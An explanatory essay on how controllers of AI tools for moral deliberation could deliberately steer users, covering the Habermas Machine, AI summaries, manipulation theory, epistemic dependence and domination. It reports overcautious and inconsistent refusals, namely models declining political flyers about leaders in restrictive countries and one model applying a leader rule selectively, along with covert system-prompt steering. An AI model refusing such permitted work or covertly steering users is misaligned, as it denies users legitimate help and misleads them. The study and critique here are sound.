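# Deliberate capture of AI-assisted moral deliberation by those who control it

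## AI tools for moral deliberation and the case for them

Moral deliberation means weighing reasons about what one ought to do or what is worth wanting. People do it alone when they wonder whether to eat meat or how much they owe an ageing parent. They also do it together. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) defines group deliberation as exchanging reasons, weighing arguments and looking for decisions that participants can justify to everyone those decisions bind. Unlike voting, which counts preferences as they stand, deliberation can change them. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) treat this difference as important in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*.

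People now do some of their moral deliberation with the help of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A deliberation tool is an AI system that people use to form, test or combine moral judgements, alone or in a group. It may advise one person, mediate within a group, or explain and summarize what other people think. Whoever controls the tool, such as a company, a ministry, a church or the organizer of a citizens' assembly, could use it to move people toward conclusions that suit the controller. How serious the danger is depends partly on what these tools do and how people build them.

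### Advice to one person

Philosophers had worked out much of the idea before chatbots were common. In *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022) imagine a woman called Flora who no longer knows what to order at lunch after hearing her friends argue about animals and the climate. She can go wrong in several ways. She may decide she ought to be a vegetarian but order the roast beef anyway. She may misapply her values because she wrongly believes that local beef has a smaller carbon footprint than imported salmon. Or her values may be mistaken, and she may half suspect it.

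Before the meal, an assistant could train her in reasoning, or find patterns in her past judgements and point out where they conflict. During the meal, it could supply facts, set out arguments for each diet, or remind her to consider the feelings of the grandmother who cooked the chicken.

*Design Sketches* (2026), from the research group Forethought, describes something closer to a product. Its "reflection scaffolding" tool is a coach for people who face a tricky situation or want to understand themselves better. The user and the tool first agree on what support the user wants. The tool then builds a psychological map of the user, which stays encrypted on the user's own device. It can draw on journals, voice notes and a calendar, and optionally on video, to pick up emotional reactions. The user does most of the talking, while the tool does most of its processing in the background and occasionally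 asks a question, restates something the user said, or objects. It helps the user separate "what I want" from "what I think I should want", and together they plan small experiments and check-ins. If it detects a mental health crisis, it refers the user to expert help. The user makes the decision, and the tool succeeds if the user still endorses that decision later.

Forethought expects that a moderately useful tool for moral deliberation would not be hard to build, since many people already use ordinary chatbots in roughly this way. It is less sure that people would adopt one. Those who would gain most may have fixed beliefs and no wish to examine them, which would matter a lot if they run governments or AI companies.

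The sketch is a rough research note that has not been tested in a trial, but there is some evidence for the Socratic part. In a 2025 experiment by Enríquez and colleagues, a language model prompted people to spell out supporting arguments and added no information of its own. Extreme positions became less common. People had become better at taking other perspectives, and the quality of their arguments did not explain the change. They also felt no less in charge than people in the comparison conditions, though feeling in charge does not show who actually steered the deliberation.

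### Mediation within a group

The best-studied tool for groups is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Its name refers to Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. The machine works like a mediator who meets each party in private and then proposes something all of them might accept:

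1. Each member of a small group, usually five people, privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes a batch of candidate "group statements", for instance 32 of them, each an attempt at common ground.
3. Another model predicts, from each person's written opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, and selects the statements that the group will see. The rule prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote.
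5. The members rank those statements themselves. The winner goes back to them, and each writes a private critique of it.
6. The machine writes revised statements using the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. The members rank these as well, then choose between the best early statement and the best revised one.

One question takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to one another.

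In the head-to-head test, 439 people in 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a group member who had received some training and could earn a bonus for each win. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%, a modest margin over amateurs. The machine also wrote longer statements (126 words on average against 105), and length affected the ratings, but participants still endorsed its statements more after a correction for length. The machine had a clearer advantage in speed, taking seconds where the mediators took several minutes.

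More importantly, people changed their minds. Tessler and colleagues measured "group agreement" as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so an 80-20 split scores 60 points. After mediation, the score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, unanimity rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change among a further 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions. So the mediated statements had an effect beyond exposure to other views. It is less clear how much this effect depends on AI, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds that the human mediator won.

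The statements represented minority opinions fairly well. Minorities made up 29% of the average divided group, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. People's opinions still shifted somewhat more often toward the majority.

The team also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population on age, ethnicity, region and other traits. On five of nine questions, there was some evidence that opinion moved the same way across separate groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier asylum from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no link between these shifts and how far the statements leaned for or against a proposal, but a text can be slanted in other ways.

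Critics have mostly disputed the word "deliberation" rather than the study's numerical results. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that finding consensus among people who never meet should not be called deliberation, and that the study did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust each other. Sætra also worries that people who see the machine as neutral will examine its statements less closely. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, finds that the design overrates agreement, confines participants to a private space and limits them to producing and rating opinions. Zaghouani concludes from this and related criticism that endorsement alone is a poor measure of quality, and that people must be able to trace and contest how a statement represents them. One proposed method is to delete a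 person's contribution, regenerate the text and see what changes.

The builders' partial reply is that a group statement can record a disagreement, and people may endorse it because it does so fairly. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) adds that participants often reported learning about other views and almost never felt unwanted pressure. Such self-reports do not settle Sætra's point about respect and trust.

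Later work has focused mostly on scale and use outside the laboratory. The same 2026 paper suggests seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the results in stages that anyone can inspect. *Habermolt* (2026) lets AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because AI can process thousands of opinions but people still have to read, write and come back. British councils have begun trying AI-supported deliberation on real policy. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a €1 million trial in which more than 1,200 residents of the London borough of Camden answered a question about adult social care. Demos' partner New Local calls it the largest trial of digital democracy in Britain.

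Enríquez and colleagues favour such tools, but judge that the parts can work in carefully designed settings and do not yet work reliably everywhere. They also prefer AI that finds agreement among statements people wrote to AI that generates the consensus itself, as the Habermas Machine does.

### Explaining what others think

A public consultation can bring in thousands of comments, far more than any official or citizen will read. A language model can condense them into a page or two, and readers then form their impression of public opinion from that summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests how faithful such summaries are. The researchers collected 300 written opinions from Americans on each of ten questions and had 18 models summarize them. To score the summaries, they gathered 4,500 human assessments, trained a separate judging model on 3,600 of them,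 and tested it on the other 900.

The models were similar in overall quality, and their summaries stopped improving beyond about 100 input opinions. In a follow-up with 1,000 fresh opinions on each of two questions, the summaries were less representative of people who thought their own view differed from most Americans'. The gap was up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for tariffs, and about 0.02 for how AI changes life. These differences are small, and the judging model agrees only moderately with human raters (a correlation of about 0.48). But every model tested showed a gap in the same direction without being instructed to produce one.

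### How such a tool is made

A deliberation tool has several layers, and different parties may control each of them.

Pretraining is the foundation, in which a developer trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The model picks up grammar and facts this way, along with whatever outlook predominates in the text. Enríquez and colleagues cite research in which models' outputs reflected values closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

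The developer then trains the model further toward desired behaviour, using examples of good answers and people's ratings of its output. For the Habermas Machine, DeepMind trained two copies of an existing model, Chinchilla. It trained one to write statements, using those that participants had rated highly, and the other to predict preferences, using participants' rankings. This training helped Chinchilla predict preferences better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer model working from instructions alone.

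Many builders skip this stage. They take a base model, a large trained model that many separate tools may share. They then write a system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user speaks. A prompt for a reflection coach might tell the model to ask questions and withhold recommendations. The builder may also connect the tool to documents, so that it retrieves relevant passages and answers from them. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues consider both a fixed set of vetted, balanced documents and a live web search. The original machine had neither and could not check facts, so ill-informed opinions could produce an ill-informed statement.

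Tools for groups also need a rule for combining opinions. Suppose five people score two statements out of seven. Four of them give statement A a 6 and the fifth gives it a 1, while all five give statement B a 4. A wins by 25 to 20 if the scores are added up, but B wins by 4 to 1 if only the least satisfied person's score counts. DeepMind researchers tried rules of both kinds in a predecessor of the Habermas Machine before settling on ranked voting, partly because a participant can manipulate a scoring rule by exaggerating. None of these rules is uniquely correct, so whoever chooses the rule has some influence over the outcome.

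### The argument for better reflection

People who agree on little else could still want tools like these. For someone who believes that animals matter as much as humans do, better reflection looks worth having whether the belief is right or wrong. If it is right, reasoning with more accurate facts and fewer logical errors should tend to favour it, and more people should come to accept it. If it is wrong, its holder has been acting on a mistake about something important and has reason to want to know. Someone who thinks animals hardly matter can make the same argument.

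O'Neill and colleagues offer some support for this. A person with nearly any set of values might recognize Flora's three troubles: failing to live up to one's values, misapplying them, and suspecting that they are mistaken. O'Neill and colleagues also cite Schaefer and Savulescu's proposal that logical skill, clear concepts, factual knowledge, openness and empathy would improve people's moral decisions whatever values they start from. Forethought is a little more guarded. It concedes that people can fully endorse decisions that are bad for the world, but leans toward the view that things go better when people decide better by their own standards.

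The argument assumes that the reflection is honest, meaning that people reach their conclusions by following the reasons and nobody has arranged those conclusions in advance.

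## What counts as capture

Capture occurs when a controller deliberately steers a tool's users for the controller's own ends, in a way the users have not accepted and would object to if they knew of it. Steering is any influence a tool has on the direction of its users' conclusions, intended or not. A controller is a person or organization that can change how the tool behaves for other people.

Suppose a health ministry that wants to spend less on long-term care offers citizens a tool for thinking about assisted dying. In the system prompt, the ministry instructs the tool to bring up the strain that a long illness puts on a family whenever a user hesitates. Users never see this instruction, and most would be angry to learn of it. This is capture, but it would not be if certain details were different.

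### The four conditions

A campaign group that sends the same citizens leaflets about the strain on families is trying to persuade them, but it has captured nothing because it cannot change the tool. The same goes for a user who tells a personal chatbot to argue for assisted dying, since this changes the tool for nobody else. Organisations not named on the screen can also have control. The ministry controls its system prompt, the company that trained the base model controls that model, and a legislature that can compel the company has some control too. The US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2026), complains that Colorado's AI law appears to coerce companies into altering their models' output to advance the state's ideological objectives. Governments whose media end up in training data have less control, and ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech*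 (2026) notes that researchers found no evidence of governments doing this to influence chatbots.

Intention separates capture from bias. If the ministry wrote no such instruction and the model learned to stress family strain from its training text, users are being steered, but this is not capture. The same is true when AI summaries of public opinion serve people with minority views slightly worse. Unintended bias can do as much damage, but it does not adapt to an auditor, whereas someone who steers on purpose can read the audit and change methods. The distinction is less clear when a controller discovers a bias and keeps it. If the ministry could easily remove the habit but leaves it in because it likes the results, it is steering deliberately, whereas if it only fails to get round to the repair, it is negligent.

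The controller's "ends" need not be selfish. A ministry that steers people because it sincerely believes assisted dying is right is still pursuing its own end, which its users have not adopted. This condition excludes strict paternalism, where a controller steers people toward something they already want. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) describes a system that exaggerates the short-term health benefits of exercise. If a user has asked for help exercising more, this deception may be wrong, but it is not capture because it serves the user's own goal.

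The exception is easy to abuse. Tarsney argues that telling benign paternalism from malign manipulation requires controversial judgements about what is rational and what is good. Permitting AI paternalism would therefore, in effect, mean tuning AI systems to the beliefs and values of their developers or regulators. In moral deliberation, the user is often trying to work out what is good. A controller who secretly settles that question for the user is serving its own ends, even if it means well.

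Open advocacy is different because users accept it. If every session began with a plain statement that the ministry favours assisted dying and that the tool will argue for it, the people who carried on would do so knowing this.

Users would not object to most of the choices that every builder has to make. A tool must put some argument first, stop somewhere and, in a group, combine opinions by some rule. Any of these choices may nudge people. Users probably wouldn't mind learning that the builder had put the arguments in alphabetical order, but they would object if they learned that the ministry had tried six orders and kept the one that produced the most support. So the same feature can be an ordinary design choice or an act of capture, depending on why the controller chose it.

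The relevant objection is the one users would make if the steering had not already changed them. Otherwise, a tool used for years to teach people to trust the ministry in everything would stop counting as captured once they did.

American consumer law may be moving toward a similar idea. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed policy statement about Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a company may break the law if it tilts a system's answers toward goals that its users never asked for and had no good reason to expect. Truthful disclosure can protect the company, but only if it is prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect. The FTC's example concerns distorted answers to factual questions, which are easier to police than moral ones.

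### Two other things called capture

In regulatory capture, an industry influences a public agency from outside until the agency serves the industry it is supposed to oversee. In the capture of a deliberation tool, the controller usually has power over the tool from the start and uses it to influence the users. Both kinds of capture can occur together, since a regulator that serves AI companies would do little to stop a company from steering its users' moral deliberation.

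The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses "value capture" to describe what happens when a person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, often a number, and the simplified version takes over. For example, someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up caring mainly about the count. Nobody has to intend this. A reflection tool that scored its users' moral consistency out of 100 could have the same effect even if its controller did not care what they concluded. If the controller designed the score to favour certain conclusions and hid this from users who would mind, that would be capture in both senses.

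### Deliberation, competition and persuasion

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI models on human feedback, distinguishes deliberation from competition, which helps explain what is wrong with capture. Deliberation includes thinking about what we want, learning about the world and from one another, and resolving disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns, buying advertisements and fighting wars. Deliberation lets people adopt views they really believe and delegate to an AI only when they trust its judgement more than their own, whereas competition pushes them toward whatever ideologies spread best and toward handing decisions to whichever AI is available first.

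Christiano wants to "decouple" deliberation from competition, so that the outcome of people's deliberation does not depend on who is winning. Everyone could stop competing until they finish deliberating, but that would be hard to achieve. Alternatively, people could have AI systems earn money for them and keep them safe while they take their time deciding what they want, then direct those systems to use their influence accordingly. Christiano has some misgivings about this, because competition also acts as a check on communities whose thinking has gone badly wrong.

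Christiano admits that persuasion often fits neither category. Alice and Bob need to talk, since each knows things the other does not and hearing a good case for a view is part of assessing it. But talking also lets Alice filter what she tells Bob, mislead him or exploit his fears, and it gives both of them a motive to become smarter quickly to manipulate the other. They could deliberate separately for a long time, but then they would not learn from each other. They could also agree to rule out some kinds of manipulation. Christiano is not sure there is a clean answer, and does not think that building AI that tries to do what its operator wants would provide one.

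Deliberation tools make this problem more pressing because an obedient AI system gives its controller what they need for capture. A controller who is competing for votes, customers or converts can use the tool to pursue them in a conversation that the user takes for deliberation.

### Manipulation with bad reasons and with good ones

Many philosophers explain manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason or stops it from working properly. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) calls this the "Bypass or Subvert View" and argues that it is false.

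The view does fit many cases. Brainwashing bypasses reason. Officials who frighten the public before proposing a security law subvert reason, because frightened people give too much weight to safety. Gorin also imagines a doctor who thinks an expensive treatment would be wasted on a very ill 90-year-old patient. The doctor tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment, rather than that 90% do, and she turns it down.

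But some manipulators leave their target's reasoning intact. In one of Gorin's cases, James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes in God and is convinced that life without God would be meaningless and not worth continuing. James looks up the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, who reflects on them, accepts them and kills himself. A defender of the view can answer that Jacques was mistaken about what makes life worth living, and that James exploited the mistake.

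Gorin therefore adds a case that involves no bad reasons. Someone plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months, and prepares by giving the friend sensible advice and sound arguments. The schemer then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks that if the friend later reads about the plot in the schemer's journal, the friend can reasonably conclude that the advice was manipulation all along. Manipulators care about whether a reason works, so they may use a good reason when it works best.

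Perhaps the two months of advice were only preparation for manipulation. Whether or not they were, users cannot rule out capture by finding that every argument a tool gave them was sound.

Tarsney judges a statement by its effect on a person's choices and beliefs, not by how it produces that effect. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move someone's choice away from what that person would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and deceptive if it does the same to a belief. Conditions are semi-ideal when the person has seen all the relevant information available to humanity and has had enough time to think. Tarsney does not assume that the person thinks well, because researchers should be able to roughly create and test the conditions.

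Suppose a woman gives a claim a 40% chance of being true and would settle on 60% under semi-ideal conditions. A statement that lowers her estimate to 30% or raises it to 90% is deceptive, because either change leaves her 30 points from 60%, when she began 20 points away.

This standard requires neither intention nor secrecy. Tarsney leaves intention out because people disagree about whether AI systems have intentions, and because a misleading system is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. Secrecy is unnecessary because an advertisement can manipulate people who know its purpose.

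Tarsney's standard would be too broad as a definition of capture because it covers accidental bias, and too narrow because it excludes a controller who, like Gorin's schemer, for the moment leads users where they would have gone anyway. The bypass view excludes that controller too. Semi-ideal conditions do help explain what it means for users to object "if they knew", which is that they would object if they had the facts about the steering and time to consider them.

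They are less helpful in identifying the right answer to a moral question. The same person might settle on a different view if given the same material in a different order. Somebody also has to decide which material is relevant, and could use that choice to steer the person's view.

### Hard cases

On September 29, 2026, the US government launched a chatbot on its website America.gov to help people find federal services and information. It runs on Google's Gemini and on Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. On its first day, it told users that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election and that fraud had not changed the result, contradicting President Trump. By September 30, it was responding to such questions by saying that it did not provide commentary on past elections, according to AFP's report in The Straits Times, *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The change may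 have come sooner, as *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that some answers changed while Trump was still speaking at the launch.

Trump's AI chatbot looks like a textbook case of capture, but the evidence is mixed. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found that on September 30 some colleagues received refusals while others were still told that Biden had won. By the time the article appeared, Lotz was getting straight answers again. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, offered Lotz several innocent explanations. The question may be so close to what the model treats as too political that chance decides whether it answers. Gemini and Grok may handle the question differently, or the site may have been repeating stored answers. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an organization that evaluates AI, agreed that it could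 be chance but added that the site's guardrails might be aligning its output with what the president or his party wants. AFP found that the chatbot kept contradicting Trump about inflation, which would be odd if someone had set out to protect him from correction.

The government controls the site, and it had an obvious motive. It is not known whether anyone acted on it, because the instructions are not public and the agency did not immediately respond when Lotz asked about them. A services website might also avoid politics for ordinary reasons. Settling the case would require the instructions from before and after the change, and the reason for any edit.

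The same gap appears on a larger scale in the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. It asked them for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The models refused 34% of the requests about the first group and 14% of those about the second. The Board sent every request in English from Australia, where such criticism is legal.

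The Board could not determine the cause. Models may pick up caution from their training data or in later training, or a company may have decided to avoid trouble with governments. Some of the caution may also reflect concern for users. When models advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places. But the Board warns that a model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable. Laws against criticism cannot fully explain the caution, because several models also refused unusually often when the subject was Taiwan.

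It would be capture if a company had quietly trained its model to spare certain rulers to protect its sales, but not if the pattern had emerged in training without anyone intending it. A user in Brisbane would see the same refusal either way. A firm that built a deliberation tool on such a model could pass the pattern on without knowing it was there. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, discusses the study alongside the FTC's proposal and notes that all but one of the FTC's examples of ideological distortion are hypothetical. So the FTC has few instances of the deliberate distortion it is worried about. The Board measured a real pattern but cannot say whether anyone intended it.

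A church chatbot that states its creed is easier to judge, because users expect the church's teaching and the church is advocating openly. But accepting the creed does not mean accepting every method of promoting it. If the chatbot used what users confided about a bereavement to time its appeals to join for when they felt worst, many of them would object, and that would be capture. Releasing the same chatbot under another name as a neutral guide to ethics would also be capture.

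It is useful for a company to publish the values it trains into its models, because outsiders can then compare the document with the models' behaviour. But publishing the values doesn't mean that users accept them. Most users will never read the document, and a commitment to "fairness" isn't enough to predict which way the model will lean on inheritance tax. The FTC's test of whether a disclosure changes what people expect seems about right here. Users who haven't read the document are still not captured if they would be content with the values on learning of them. If the company publishes one set of values and trains in another, it cannot use the document as a defence when someone complains.

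Finally, capture can occur even when the controller's moral view is correct. Suppose a company rightly believes that animals matter far more than most people think, and secretly biases its tool until millions of users agree. This is still capture, because the company is deliberately promoting its own view by means its users would reject. The users now believe something true, but a different owner could have used the same tool to lead them just as easily to something false, and they cannot tell which kind of owner they have. Someone who cares only about results and is certain of the company's view may still welcome the outcome, and calling it capture does not prove that person wrong.

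### Checking moral answers

Reporters could check America.gov against the record, which shows 306 electoral votes for Biden and 232 for Trump, but no record settles whether assisted dying is wrong. If a government chatbot had leaned toward allowing it on Tuesday and forbidding it on Wednesday, people might have noticed the change, but they could not have agreed on which answer was distorted. People often discover bad factual advice without looking for it, as when a navigation app's long route makes a driver late. But a person can hold a mistaken moral view for life without encountering proof of the mistake that everyone would accept.

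A change of mind is weak evidence of capture, because deliberation is partly meant to change minds. Support for reducing the prison population rose in the British assembly that used the Habermas Machine, but either good arguments or a slanted tool could have caused the shift. User satisfaction is also weak evidence that a tool has not been captured, since a competent controller would try to keep users satisfied.

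Auditors can still examine how a tool treats questions and arguments without knowing the right answers. The Oversight Board gave models identically worded requests to criticize different targets and counted the refusals. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, it found that the odds of refusal were about 8.6 times as high for restrictive places. The estimate is rough, with an interval from 2.8 to 27, but the direction is clear. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, produced a flyer against Donald Trump and against King Charles all five times. It declined all five times for Xi Jinping, for the king of Thailand and for the Saudi crown prince, sometimes citing a rule against targeting any political leader, which it had not applied to Trump or Charles.

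Similar checks would work on a moral question. Auditors can put one dilemma to a tool in several wordings and see whether its advice changes. They can ask informed supporters and opponents of assisted dying for their best arguments, then count how many of those arguments the tool ever raises. Tarsney describes a more direct check, which compares people's views before they use a system, after they use it, and after they have had ample information and time. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model, so at scale other AI systems would have to do much of the checking.

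All these checks depend on judging which cases are alike and which arguments deserve mention. A model that hesitates over the Thai king may be responding to a real difference, since Thailand prosecutes its king's critics and Britain does not. People who disagree about morality will also disagree about some of these judgements, though probably less. Both sides of the assisted dying debate could accept that a fair tool mentions unbearable pain and the pressure relatives may put on the dying.

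A careful controller's tool could still pass checks for consistency and omissions. For example, it could give appeals to tradition slightly less space in every conversation without leaving anything out. Failing a check is evidence of steering, but not of intent. To establish capture, investigators would also need the system prompts, the training records and someone willing to explain who made a change and why.

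## How dependence on a tool gives its controller power

Most of what anyone believes rests on evidence that other people hold. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists personal examples, including the beliefs that smoking causes lung cancer and that a stalling car needs its carburettor rebuilt. Hardwig could investigate any one such belief, but nobody lives long enough to investigate them all.

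Epistemic dependence means relying on a source for beliefs that one cannot practically check. Hardwig argues that it is often rational. A patient who has good reason to think that a cardiologist has done the necessary inquiry has good reason to believe the diagnosis, even without understanding it. A patient who works out the diagnosis alone will probably get it wrong. Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have run the experiment alone.

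Hardwig allows that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is protecting colleagues. Such suspicions matter less between equals, who can test each other's arguments and will eventually catch a biased colleague. A layperson mostly has to accept what the expert says, so the expert's motives matter a great deal.

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) extend Hardwig's point to AI. People increasingly turn to language models for what they would once have got from experts, journalists or a search engine. The team works at Google, which builds some of these models.

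### From dependence to power

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson treated the power of A over B as equal to the dependence of B on A, or P<sub>ab</sub> = D<sub>ba</sub>. B's dependence rises with how much B wants something that A can grant or withhold, and falls as it becomes easier for B to get it elsewhere. A home builder depends heavily on a lender if the builder badly wants the house and no one else will lend. Emerson did not give an exact formula for combining the two factors and thought researchers would have to find one by measurement.

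On this account, the same company can have a lot of power over one user and hardly any over another. Someone who asks a chatbot about vegetarianism out of curiosity, then argues about the answer with a sister, depends on the chatbot very little, while someone who desperately wants to do right by a dying parent and has nobody else to ask depends on it heavily. So the people most exposed to capture may be those who care most about doing right and have the fewest other people to ask.

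Controllers also depend on users, because a company needs them for revenue. But losing one user in a million barely reduces that revenue, while the user may lose a trusted adviser. Emerson lists four ways for such a relationship to become more equal. The weaker party can want what the stronger party provides less or find other sources of it, and the stronger party can come to value the relationship more or lose its own alternatives. The stronger party typically loses its alternatives when weaker parties form a coalition. A tool's users rarely form one, because most have never met and have no way to make decisions together.

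However, Emerson's definition does not quite fit steering. It measures A's power over B by how much of B's resistance A could overcome, and that power becomes visible only when A demands something B does not want. Someone who steers users through a tool may demand nothing of them and meet no resistance.

Robert Dahl looked for power in open disputes, by asking who got their way. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added the power to keep a grievance off the agenda. The political theorist Steven Lukes added the power to shape what people believe and want, so that no dispute arises. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power* (2013) quotes Lukes asking whether it is not "the supreme exercise of power" to give people the desires one wants them to have.

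A health ministry that favours assisted dying could win a vote on it, or keep the question of safeguards out of the debate. If it controlled a deliberation tool, it could also influence what citizens want for their own parents. People bring such a tool the questions they are still undecided about, which makes it well suited to Lukes's kind of power, the power to shape what people want.

Dependence can also change people's values without anyone intending it. Emerson imagines a young woman with a strict upbringing who badly wants to date. A man who occasionally takes her out starts making sexual advances, and she may relax her moral code so that giving in hurts less. Emerson calls this "cost reduction" and points out that it leaves the man's power unchanged. Similarly, a religious user whose favourite tool keeps presenting religious scruples as a curiosity could let go of them to make the conversations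 more comfortable, but would still be just as dependent on the tool.

### Power that nobody uses

A controller may never use this power, but the philosopher Philip Pettit has argued for decades that unused power can still make people unfree. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit traces the idea to ancient Rome, where having a master made a person unfree, and gives the example of a slave whose master happens to be kind.

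*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies Pettit's 1996 definition of domination to algorithms and the companies that own them. Under this definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices the other is in a position to make, even if it never does so.

Steering can count as interference in this sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Pettit includes misrepresenting a person's options as well as removing or replacing them. Wrecking someone's bicycle interferes with the choice to ride it, and so does persuading a credulous owner that only idiots ride bicycles. Pettit also requires interference to be more or less intentional and to make the person's choice worse, so neither an accidental bias nor locking the drinks cupboard for a grateful alcoholic would qualify. This account of interference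 comes close to the definition of capture. A company that could capture its tool at will and with impunity therefore dominates its users even while the tool's advice is honest.

Users have a practical reason to mind, because the company can stop being honest whenever it chooses. A firm can be sold, or an election can change who runs a ministry, while users keep their habits and their trust. People may also adjust to power before anyone uses it. Hamilton's example is a person who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements will not spoil the surprise. A citizen who thinks the ministry might read the transcripts may likewise hide doubts about its policy, and will deliberate worse as a result. This harm affects only users who suspect that someone might be watching.

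Critics object that Pettit's view makes domination too common. Marilyn Friedman points out that anyone with a gift for persuasion could talk gullible people out of their savings, and a loving carer could easily hurt the person in their care. It seems odd to say that both are dominating someone. One answer is that an ability counts only if the person who has it could use it without risking a penalty, and laws against fraud and abuse create that risk here. By that standard, how far a tool's controller dominates its users depends on what penalties it would face for steering them and whether anyone would find out.

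Pettit thinks that only outside checks reduce domination, so a company's sincere promise not to steer its users would not make it less dominating. This seems slightly too strict, since employees can leak evidence that the company broke a public promise, and reporters can test whether the company is keeping it. But the promise then works by helping outsiders check the company.

AI might even reduce domination, but the argument for this does not cover captured tools. Hamilton discusses the argument, by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, that algorithms have no will of their own and leave less to the moods and prejudices of officials. A chatbot might well treat a troubled parishioner more evenly than an irritable priest would. Sparks and Jayaram require, however, that the algorithm not simply transmit its creators' will, and a captured tool transmits the will of whoever controls it.

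### The argument in steps

Together, these ideas support an argument about deliberation tools:

1. People rely on a tool for moral judgements.
2. They cannot readily check what it tells them.
3. Leaving it is costly.
4. Its controller can change it for all of them at once.
5. Therefore the controller gains power over their moral conclusions.

None of the premises has to be completely true, because power comes in degrees. Some of them have much better support than others.

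### How much people rely on AI for moral judgement

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagined an app that would let users type in a moral dilemma and get an answer, much as they get directions from Google Maps. Rice University's *‘A natural fit’* reports that Howell no longer regards the app as just a thought experiment.

It is hard to say how many people use AI this way. Marchal and colleagues write that millions around the world treat language models as companions, thought partners and guides, and often ask them for personal advice. That is good evidence that people consult AI about their lives, but weaker evidence that they take moral conclusions from it. Personal and moral advice are difficult to separate, since whether to leave a marriage or report a colleague is partly a moral question even if the user never calls it one.

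Asking for advice also doesn't mean following it. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) reviews studies of AI that supports professional decisions, in which some users accepted wrong recommendations and others ignored good ones because they preferred their own judgement. The people who changed their views after using the Habermas Machine had criticized and ranked its statements, which is quite different from obeying an app.

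The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the premise: many people use AI to think through moral questions, and an unknown share of them let it decide.

### Taking moral conclusions on trust

Philosophers disagree about whether people should ever let someone else decide a moral question for them. Many are troubled because, as Brick points out in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, taking someone's word that eating meat is wrong seems worse than working it out oneself, while taking someone's word that it is raining seems just as good as looking out of the window.

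Those who think it is worse, known as pessimists about moral deference, disagree about why. Alison Hills and others say that a person who defers does not understand why the act is wrong, and so may be unable to explain it or to judge the next case. Howell is concerned with virtue, which requires more than holding correct opinions. A more radical suggestion is that people feel uneasy about moral deference because they doubt that there are moral facts to report.

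Optimists reply that deference can be the responsible choice. Suppose a man is deciding whether to move his mother into a care home and knows that old resentments cloud his judgement. If a wise aunt sees the situation more clearly, he will probably treat his mother better by doing what the aunt says. David Enoch bases a general argument for deference on the duty to reduce one's risk of doing wrong. *Testimony and Moral Understanding*, a 2013 blog post, takes a middle position, granting that moral understanding is valuable but denying that this is a reason to refuse moral testimony while an inquiry is still going on. On this view, the man can trust his aunt now and work out later why she was right.

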